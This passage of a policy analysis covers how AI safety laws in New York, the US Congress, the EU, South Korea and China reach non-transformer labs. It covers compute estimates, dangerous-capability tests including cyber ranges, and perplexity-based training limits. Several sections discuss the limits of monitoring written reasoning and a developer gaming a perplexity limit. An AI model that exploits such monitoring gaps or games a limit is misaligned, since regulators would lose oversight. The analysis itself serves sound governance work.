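New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally had its own definitions. It covered only models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York's law into line with California's.

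The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final wording. The definition of a foundation model, the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue requirement are the same as California's, so the results for the three labs are too, with some differences at the edges:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.
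- Large developers must register with the state, disclose their main owners and pay towards the cost of supervision.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, but again only for large developers.
- Accredited New York universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no such limit, though California would presumably need some connection with a company to enforce it. Neither state is likely to pursue a lab in Paris with no American customers.

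New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement it. The office might be able to clarify whether a latent world model is a foundation model, which no California agency can do by regulation. It can also consider new reporting requirements, but it cannot lower the compute threshold or extend the law to developers below it. From 2028 it will publish a yearly report that may recommend changes to the law.

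Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. An audit could reveal a great deal about a lab with an unfamiliar design, but only if the lab counts as a large frontier developer. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in the state laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. That consensus makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in several states, but states that copy California's definitions will also miss the labs those definitions leave out.

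### Would a federal law close the gap?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give federal officials much more power than California has, but over nearly the same models. It uses the 10^26 figure and the same three-part definition of a foundation model, and also requires that someone has made the model available or used it in interstate or foreign commerce. A lab that had kept its model to itself might argue that its model doesn't meet this condition.

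Above that threshold, the bill sorts developers partly by what they spend. A large frontier developer would be one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one would need revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a research company is working at the frontier. But a company must meet both conditions, so Lab A, which has no customers, would stay in the lowest category at least until its revenue passed $50 million.

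Large developers would need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. Very large ones would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer were in the lowest category. This could stop Lab A before it released anything, which no official can do under SB 53. But the Secretary would need evidence of the danger, and Lab A would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit that might provide it.

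None of these powers would apply to Lab B. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold by regulation, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. When raising the threshold, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those are a reason to lower it.

The states might not be able to step in either. The bill would bar them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts read "frontier AI" broadly, California could no longer act on its own finding about smaller companies by passing a disclosure law for them. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate how people use AI.

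The Senate negotiators may be taking a different approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports, citing Reuters, that their bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. A capability standard could cover Lab B. But Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as US companies with such models, and the negotiators might still use compute to define "most advanced" when they write the text. The bill would also override state AI laws.

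### A separate threshold for biological models

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, is the main American precedent for treating one kind of model differently. It required companies to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

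The difference made sense because a model that can design proteins might help someone design a toxin, and biological models are usually much smaller than leading language models. The general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. The order identified biological models by their training data, so officials did not have to decide whether a network was a transformer or something newer.

A government could write a similar rule for models trained mainly on video or sensor data, but choosing the compute threshold would be much harder. With biological models, the government could name the harm it feared and see how the data related to it. Nobody has a comparable account of how much compute makes a latent world model dangerous, so a threshold would be close to a guess.

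The word "primarily" was another weakness. A developer could train a model on a large amount of biological data and even more text, and the higher threshold would apply. The lower biological threshold would not cover Lab B either, because Lab B trains on ordinary text and uses only half that much compute.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The government set that figure by decree, so it can change the threshold without a new law. To fall under the safety duties, an AI system must meet the threshold, use the most advanced technology, and pose a serious and widespread risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and prepare to handle safety incidents.

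The extra conditions can only remove systems from the category, so Lab B is outside it. Lab A could not use the argument it would make in California, because the Korean duties apply to AI systems whether or not they use a foundation model. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce predictions, as a world model does. But the duties fall on businesses that supply AI or use it in their products and services, so Lab A is probably outside the Act while it only does research.

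South Korea also has rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, health care and transport, and these do not depend on compute. If a Korean power company used Lab A's model to help run its plants, those rules might apply even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous in general.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also go through a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

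Labs B and C would therefore have duties in China as soon as they opened their services to the public there, however little compute they had used. Many of the measures' requirements concern the content users see, including its political content, so compliance would not show that Lab B's model was safe from misuse in a cyberattack. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese lab that kept a model like Lab B's for its own researchers could remain exempt however capable the model became.

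## How much compute do these labs use, and how much could they afford?

Real companies rarely publish their training compute as a single number. Some publish enough about a model's size, data or chips for an outsider to work it out. Where a developer gives only chips and hours, the estimates below assume Nvidia H100s, the successor to the A100. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that is a common assumption for what a training run achieves. One chip then performs:

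10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour

Small networks often use less of a chip's capacity than this, so the figures for small models are more likely to be too high than too low.

### Estimates for real models

The small recursive models use remarkably little. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, on a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. This took four H100s about three days, which is 288 chip-hours or 4 × 10^20 FLOP. (The 6 × N × D formula would be a poor guide, because this model runs its network 21 times in each training step.)

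The compute used by Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the 27-million-parameter puzzle solver, can be estimated from the time and cost of a run. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives these as 9 hours 16 minutes and $148.50 for a run on hidden puzzles. The run presumably included training, since *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains on each puzzle's examples before answering. This works out to $16 an hour, which would pay for eight H100s at $2 an hour each. A copy of the model's documentation on Hugging Face also describes an eight-chip setup, and running eight H100s for that long implies about 10^20 FLOP. According to the same documentation, a laptop can train the Sudoku version in about ten hours.

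A newer recursive model needs no more compute. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports training it on ARC-AGI in five days with eight RTX 4090s, which are consumer graphics cards. Even if those cards were as fast as H100s, the total would be below 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. The paper leaves a rival design out of the ARC-AGI comparison because training it would have taken 97 days on the same cards. Even that run would have stayed below 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

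These are all puzzle solvers, but Sapient has since applied its design to language. A copy of its documentation on Codekk describes HRM-Text, a text generator with 1 billion parameters that trains on 16 H100s in about 46 hours. That is about 736 chip-hours, or about 10^21 FLOP. Lab B used fifty times as much for a far more capable model.

For latent world models, the best public evidence is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta before starting AMI Labs. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) calculated in *V-JEPA 2* that training their largest version on long, high-resolution video clips throughout would take about 60 years on one A100. They instead used short, low-resolution clips for most of the run, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4 to about 62,600 A100 hours. An A100 at 40% of its rated speed performs 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP an hour, so the total is about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

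The formula gives a lower figure. V-JEPA 2 has about 1 billion parameters and cuts each short clip into 2,048 patches. The first 240,000 training steps each used 3,072 clips, so D is about 1.5 trillion and C is about 9 × 10^21. The last 12,000 steps used longer, higher-resolution clips, which adds roughly 4 × 10^21. The formula leaves out some of the compute used to compare patches in long clips, so the estimate from chip time is probably more accurate. Even at their full rated speed, the A100s would have performed only 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

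Liquid AI publishes what the formula needs. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained its LFM2 models on 10 to 12 trillion tokens. For the version with 2.6 billion parameters, that gives:

6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

or about 1.6 × 10^23 with the lower token count. A newer model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 8.3 billion parameters but uses only 1.5 billion of them for each token. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe training it on 35 trillion tokens, enlarging its vocabulary and then training the whole model on another 2.8 trillion. That comes to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. (A separate stage that trained only the new vocabulary adds less than 2%.) Liquid AI also used distillation, so the official European total could be higher if the teacher's work counts.

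Liquid AI builds these models to run on phones and laptops, but both used more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, so they meet both parts of the European Commission's indicator for general-purpose AI. Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model falls below the compute threshold, at no more than 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Its 700-million-parameter model used about as much compute as Lab B.

Training compute is much harder to estimate for world models that generate video. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with a version of Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, that has 7 billion parameters and trained on 20 million hours of video. If Cosmos split video into 512 patches per second, as V-JEPA 2 does, and trained on each hour once, its training would have taken about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Both assumptions are guesses, and the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. If it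 is ten times too low, Cosmos would be over the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^23? | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Small recursive | 1 × 10^20 | No | No | No | Inferred from a bill |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Small recursive | 4 × 10^20 | No | No | No | Chips and hours |
| HRM-Text 1B | Recursive, for language | 1 × 10^21 | No | No | No | Chips and hours |
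| V-JEPA 2 | Latent world model | 1–3 × 10^22 | No | No | No | Chip time and formula |
| LFM2-2.6B | Efficient non-transformer | 1.6–1.9 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | Parameters and tokens |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | Efficient non-transformer | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | Parameters and tokens |
| Cosmos 7B | Generated video | Perhaps 1.5 × 10^24 | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | Guess |

The Liquid AI estimates are the most reliable. The figures for the recursive models could be several times too high or too low without changing any answer in the table.

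The table omits AMI Labs and World Labs because neither appears to have published the parameter counts and data sizes, or the chip-hours, needed to estimate its models' training compute. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these two startups, the best funded in the field, exceed any compute threshold. V-JEPA 2 is a poor guide to what AMI Labs may be training now, because Meta built it as a research project and AMI Labs has far more money to spend on a single idea.

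### What it costs to cross each line

At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, reaching 10^26 takes about 70 million chip-hours. That would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than nine months. Sapient's documentation puts the price of an H100 at $2 an hour, which gives these costs:

| Line | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $140 million |

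A lab's cost would double if it paid $4 an hour or got only 20% of the rated speed. Newer chips do more work in an hour but also cost more to rent, so they reduce a lab's costs by less than they reduce its computing time.

At these prices, Lab A's training run would cost about $280 million, Lab C's $2.8 million and Lab B's $70,000. V-JEPA 2 would cost about $40,000 to train, and the Tiny Recursive Model less than $600.

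These prices cover one successful run, and a lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that in 2025 and 2026 about 40% of all AI compute goes into training models that companies release. Most of the rest goes into research experiments and running models for customers. If a lab divided its compute the same way and spent $140 million on a training run, it would spend about $350 million on compute in total. A research lab with no customers should need less.

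### Which labs have the money?

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion and World Labs raised $1 billion within weeks of each other in early 2026, according to siliconsandstudio in the newsletter *TECH-EXTRA*. Neither company sells a mature product, it adds. A 10^26 training run would cost about 14% of AMI Labs' money, or about a third including other compute costs. A run the size of Lab A's would cost about 27%, or about two-thirds including those other costs. AMI Labs could therefore afford to build a model like Lab A's, but probably only once before it had to raise more.

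World Labs' budget is harder to estimate now that AMD owns the company. AMD designs AI chips and could presumably supply enough of them for any of these training runs.

Other startups are working with less. Fortune (2026) describes Overworld, a "tiny" Rhode Island company that makes video game worlds. It is probably the closest real match for Lab C. Overworld's investor, Kindred Ventures, also backs Causal Labs, which is building models to predict the weather. A model that only predicted the weather would stay outside the EU's general-purpose rules however much compute it used.

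V-JEPA 2 gives world-model labs some reason to want to spend $140 million on one run. When Assran and colleagues increased the number of parameters from 300 million to 1 billion, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 1.5 points. More video added 1.0 point, and longer training added 0.8. These gains are modest, and reaching 10^26 FLOP would take at least 3,500 times as much compute as V-JEPA 2 used. By the formula, a lab could reach 10^26 FLOP by training a network of 200 billion parameters on about 45 million hours of video, divided up as in V-JEPA 2. That is over twice the amount of video used for Cosmos, though a lab could show the network the same video more than once.

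A well-funded world-model lab could probably cross every compute threshold in force today, but it would probably do so only if it expected training at that scale to be worthwhile. Whether the rules covered it would then also depend on what its model could do or produce, whether the model was on the market and how much revenue the company had. AMI Labs would meet the FRONTIER Act's spending test only if, within three years, it spent nearly all the money it has raised.

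The output condition is the easiest of these for a lab to meet, sometimes by accident. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions about videos. A lab that did the same to make its product easier to use would have a model that generates text, and its compute would then be relevant to the European Commission.

Small reasoning models, by contrast, are designed to use little compute. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that doubling the Tiny Recursive Model's layers from two to four, while cutting the number of repetitions to keep compute about the same, reduced its accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because a bigger network memorises a small data set instead of learning the method. A lab taking this approach might be able to afford more than 10^25 operations but have no use for the extra compute. The result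 might be different with far more data, and Sapient's compute already rose about tenfold when it moved into language.

### How many models will cross the lines?

The thresholds were high when lawmakers chose them, but they stay fixed while the industry grows. Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They project that total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year and assume that 30% to 40% of it trains released models. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

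| Line | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, the real counts fell inside the intervals every time. This is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, because they had used data from those years to build the method. They also used a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

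The counts include models of every kind and from every country, so the EU would not have to supervise all 165. But even half would mean about two models for each of the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, unless the unit grew. Those officials would have little reason to look for a startup that had not crossed any threshold. The forecast also excludes unreleased models, so Lab A would not appear in it.

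Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, as Erben and colleagues suggested for the EU, could keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But this could remove much of the coverage that compute thresholds provide for alternative-paradigm labs. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the threshold above 10^27 FLOP. A model like Lab A's trained that year would be well below the threshold, although the same model would have exceeded every threshold in 2026.

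Keeping up with a threshold that rises with the largest models would also be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^27 operations costs $1.4 billion, more than AMI Labs has raised. Kumar and Manning draw on an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year, so if rental prices stayed the same, the cost would fall to about $510 million in two years. The large language model companies could pay that out of revenue, but a research lab would have to persuade its investors. A rising threshold makes sense if danger comes mainly from the largest models, but there is no particular reason to expect this to be true of labs that use other methods.

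Lowering the compute threshold would make the rules cover too many models. By the end of 2023, the database Kumar and Manning used already listed 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, and it is least complete for small models. A threshold low enough to include HRM-Text would apply to anyone with about $1,500 to spend on renting chips.

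## Would dangerous-capability tests work on a model that does not use language?

If training compute is a poor guide to what a lab's model can do, the obvious alternative is to test the model directly, as developers and governments already do with language models. How well their tests would work on other designs depends on which parts of the tests use language.

### Three current tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus experiments, such as working out why a procedure failed. The tester gives the model a written description of the problem, often with a picture. In the multiple-response version, the model also receives a list of statements and earns the mark only if it picks all the true ones and no others. Even experts scored only 21.1% on the questions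 that need no picture, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Meta ran the VCT on its Code World Model, which is a language model for programming despite its name. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the model scored about as well as the experts.

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers often use a cyber range, a practice network that the model can attack without harming anyone. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes an open version. The model has to break into web applications and then move through an internal network like a company's. It receives a written task and acts by issuing commands and writing code. Software records what it does and checks for evidence that the attack worked. The leading models already complete a fair share of these tasks. Governments use similar tools. *The Role of AI Safety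 Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes Inspect, a toolkit from the UK's AI Security Institute, as a framework for evaluating large language models that includes cybersecurity tests.

The best-known test of automated AI research is RE-Bench, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It compares AI agents with human experts on machine learning engineering, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Amazon ran RE-Bench on one of its own models to help judge whether the model could replace human researchers.

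In RE-Bench, the model receives a written problem and working but mediocre code, and has a limited time to improve the code. A program then measures the result, for example how fast the code runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) uses a similar setup for 36 tasks, with an expert's solution for comparison, and tested each of seven models three times on every task. The eight tasks in *TasteVal* (2026) measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results, separately from how well it writes the code.

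| | VCT | AgentCyberRange | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Written question, often a picture | Written task and a practice network | Written problem, starting code and a time limit |
| What comes out | A choice of statements | Commands and code | Improved code |
| How testers score it | Against an answer key | Evidence that the attack worked | Measured performance of the code |
| Where language is essential | Question and answer | Instructions and commands | Instructions and code |

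The VCT depends on language from start to finish. In the other two tests, the tester states the goal in language and the model acts through language, but the software scores only what happened on the computer. A system that does not use language would get the same score for the same result. This makes cyber and AI research tests easier to adapt, at least in principle, than a test of biological knowledge.

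### What the tests would show for other designs

All three tests work almost unchanged on a diffusion language model, since it reads and writes text. The main adjustment is to allow enough rounds of refinement, because a setting chosen for speed may give worse answers. The tests need no adjustment for Lab B's model.

The Tiny Recursive Model, a small reasoning model trained on puzzles, would score zero on these dangerous-capability tests. It takes in a grid of coloured squares and returns another grid, so it cannot read a virology question or type a command. There is still good reason to think it is harmless, because its training data contained nothing about viruses or computer networks, but its test scores would add no further evidence.

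It also applies only to that model. Sapient's HRM-Text uses a related design and produces text, so testers can give it the ordinary questions.

A latent world model would also give no usable answers. Lab A's model could take in the photograph that accompanies a VCT question, but it would return a list of numbers that nobody could grade. A tester could get answers by connecting it to a language model, as Meta's researchers did with V-JEPA 2. However, most of the combined system's knowledge of viruses would probably come from the language model, so the tester would also need to test the language model alone and attribute only the difference in scores to the world model.

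Lab C's customers type requests, so a tester could enter a VCT question and receive a video. The answer key would be useless for grading the video, but an expert might learn something by checking whether it showed a laboratory technique correctly.

### Reading a blank result

A model can score nothing because it lacks the capability, or because the test cannot reach it. These look identical on a score sheet.

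Even ordinary language models cannot take every part of some dangerous-capability tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out 172 of the VCT's 279 questions because they need images, and states that the result applies only to the remaining text questions. This is the right way to report it, because counting the 172 as wrong answers would have made Beam look much safer than anyone had shown it to be.

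A tester can tell the two explanations apart by adding an easy, harmless task in the same format. If a model cannot answer a written question about washing glassware, its failure on a question about growing viruses does not show whether it knows how to grow them. The tester can also examine the training data, as with the puzzle solver. The most demanding check is to train the model further on the dangerous task and see how quickly it improves, since a determined user with a copy of the model could do the same.

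### How researchers assessed biological sequence models

Biological sequence models have recognised hazards even though they do not use language, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) cannot test them. Evo 2, for example, learned from DNA by predicting the next letter of a genome, roughly as a language model learns from text. It can score and generate genetic sequences, but it cannot answer the VCT's written questions about failed experiments.

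Evo 2's developers tried to make it safer by leaving certain viruses out of its training data, including those known to infect humans. They then tested how well it predicted the sequences of these viruses and the effects of mutations in them. It did poorly, which they took as a sign that it had little relevant knowledge.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, wanted to know whether that would hold against someone who set out to misuse the model. They noted that testers had no framework for biological models comparable to those for language models, and proposed one. They began with the harm, which was that someone might use a model to help design a dangerous virus, and worked back to three abilities that would be useful for it:

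- predicting the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans
- predicting how mutations change a virus
- predicting how severe an infection would be.

The second and third can be compared with published laboratory measurements. None of the three requires the model to answer a question. For severity, Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the numbers inside the network rather than using the model's output. They did this to see whether those numbers contained the relevant information.

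The safeguard was weak. After further training on the excluded kind of data, Evo 2 recovered part of the missing ability, most easily for close relatives of the viruses in the new data and much less for distant ones. The probes also found useful information in the model before this training, so the low scores were partly a failure to draw out what it could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from a similar study that filtering the data is not enough by itself.

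Scores on these tests are evidence that a model contains relevant knowledge, but a regulator can't tell from them how much more likely an attack has become. Predicting the known properties of a virus is easier than designing one that works, and building it would still take a laboratory and a good deal of skill.

Still, probes and further training would both work on Lab A's model. A probe needs only a model's internal representations, which are most of what a latent world model produces. But the tests would lack a starting point, because nobody has an agreed list of dangerous things that a world model might do, or measurements to test it against.

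### What a test for a world model would need

A world model does not act by itself. If it ever becomes dangerous, it will be when someone connects it to a planner that chooses actions, and perhaps to a machine that carries them out. Dangerous-capability tests therefore need to cover the whole system.

V-JEPA 2 shows how a tester could give a goal to a model that does not use language. Meta's researchers trained a version of the model on less than 62 hours of robot video and used it to control robot arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the training data. They gave each goal as a picture, such as a cup in a new position. The planner used the model to predict the results of possible movements, then chose the movements whose predicted result was closest to the model's representation of the picture. The robots could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere without written instructions.

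A dangerous-capability test could use the same method. Suppose testers worry that Lab A's model could help someone sabotage a chemical plant. They would build a simulated plant, set an unsafe condition as the target, and measure how often the model reached it before the plant's protections stopped it. They would then give the same job to ordinary control software and to a skilled engineer, because a model that does no better than the tools people already have adds little danger. They would also set a harmless target, such as a normal temperature change, to check whether the model could operate the simulator at all.

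This would be expensive, and somebody would have to repeat it for drones, laboratory robots and each other use that caused concern. The result would also depend on how accurate the simulation was. A planner might fail in the real plant because the simulator left out friction, or succeed there in a way the simulator did not allow.

Several existing tests cover neighbouring ground:

- **Physical understanding.** IntPhys 2, which Meta released in 2025, uses pairs of videos that match until something impossible happens in one of them, such as an object vanishing. A world model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video. This is a test that Lab A's model could take tomorrow.
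- **Accidents.** OpenAI's Safety Gym, from 2019, puts simulated robots in a room with hazards and counts how often they touch one on the way to a goal. It needs no language.
- **Judgement.** Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark checks whether models that control robots recognise unsafe situations and instructions. It was built for models that understand language, so it would not work for Lab A.

A good score on IntPhys 2 shows general ability, as a good science exam result does for a language model. Safety Gym tests whether a system avoids causing harm by accident. The VCT and the cyber ranges are meant to measure how much a system would help someone who wanted to cause a disaster, and neither IntPhys 2 nor Safety Gym measures that.

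### Safeguards that also assume language

Safeguards would have to change as well as tests. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and this works, when it does, because the request and the refusal are both in words. Lab A's planner receives a target described by numbers or pictures. A developer could program it to reject any plan whose predicted outcome crossed a safety limit, but that would protect people only if the predictions were right and the user could not remove the limit.

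Developers also monitor the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. A latent world model produces no text to monitor, and the small recursive models pose the same problem because they refine their answers in internal numbers. If Sapient's approach led to a highly capable language model, testers could ask it the usual questions but might have no written reasoning to inspect.

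### The Joint Research Centre's yardsticks

A regulator would prefer a single measure to a separate test for every hazard. The Joint Research Centre's outside experts have proposed one such measure for each of the AI Act's two standards, "high-impact capabilities" and "significant generality".

Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying high-impact capabilities by combining a model's scores on general benchmarks into a weighted total. The benchmarks they suggest include MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest problems in MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). A statistical method called principal components analysis sets the weights by finding the combination of scores that accounts for most of the differences between models, on the theory that a model good at one benchmark is usually good at the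 others. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

This would work very well for Lab B. Its model would score the same as the best public models, and the amount of compute used would not matter. The specific benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish the leading models from those slightly behind, but Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating them every six months.

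Lab A would have no total, because all four benchmarks are written questions. Even if someone found a way to include a world model, the weights would be doubtful, because they come from the pattern of scores across existing models. That pattern gives no information about a system that predicts machinery very well but cannot read.

Generality is more promising. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from psychologists' theories of intelligence and settle on four broad abilities:

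- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They would rate how much of each ability a test question demands, find the level of difficulty a model can handle, compare that level with human performance, and combine the results into one measure of generality. Most of these abilities do not obviously require language. For instance, a planner searches through possible actions, and a latent world model has to form abstractions.

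Much then depends on how the scores are averaged. Suppose Lab A's system scored 0.8 out of 1 on three of the abilities and 0 on comprehension and expression. The ordinary average would be (0.8 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.6, which might be enough for the system to count as general-purpose. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root, would be 0. Burden and colleagues consider both kinds of average, along with others, and leave the choice and the pass mark to the regulator. The choice of average would make little difference for a language model with fairly even scores, but it could decide whether the EU's rules on general-purpose models applied to Lab A.

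They also argue that a regulator should look at a model together with the systems people might build around it. That would help with Lab A, since its model can do very little until someone adds a planner.

Vanschoren's study for the same collection adds direct tests of harmful behaviour, because a model with ordinary general scores can still be dangerous in one area. To save money, developers would run the most costly tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that someone intends to use in a high-risk field. Lab A's model could easily fail to meet the first condition for lack of a score. It would meet the second if the lab planned to sell to chemical plants. The testers would still have to build their own tests, however, because the general test frameworks that Vanschoren lists work by giving prompts to language models.

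### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes largely from training better predictors of data, and that developers should therefore compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n tokens, then:

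loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train past a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits on how capable AI becomes, according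 to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures what training achieved instead of what went into it. A lab that found a far more efficient method could not stay under the limit just by using few chips. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes this point, noting that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. If Lab B's model owed its ability to unusually good pre-training, its perplexity would reflect that.

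But its ability might come from something else. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply in December, chief science officer Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

First, loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, at 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found a similar effect in models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast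 as among the best open models overall.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen a model's perplexity on purpose without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely useful, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

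The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports a related worry from the same post, that companies could use the time to find better ways to train models. If some of those methods did not involve predicting text, the limit would have encouraged companies to build models that its measure did not cover.

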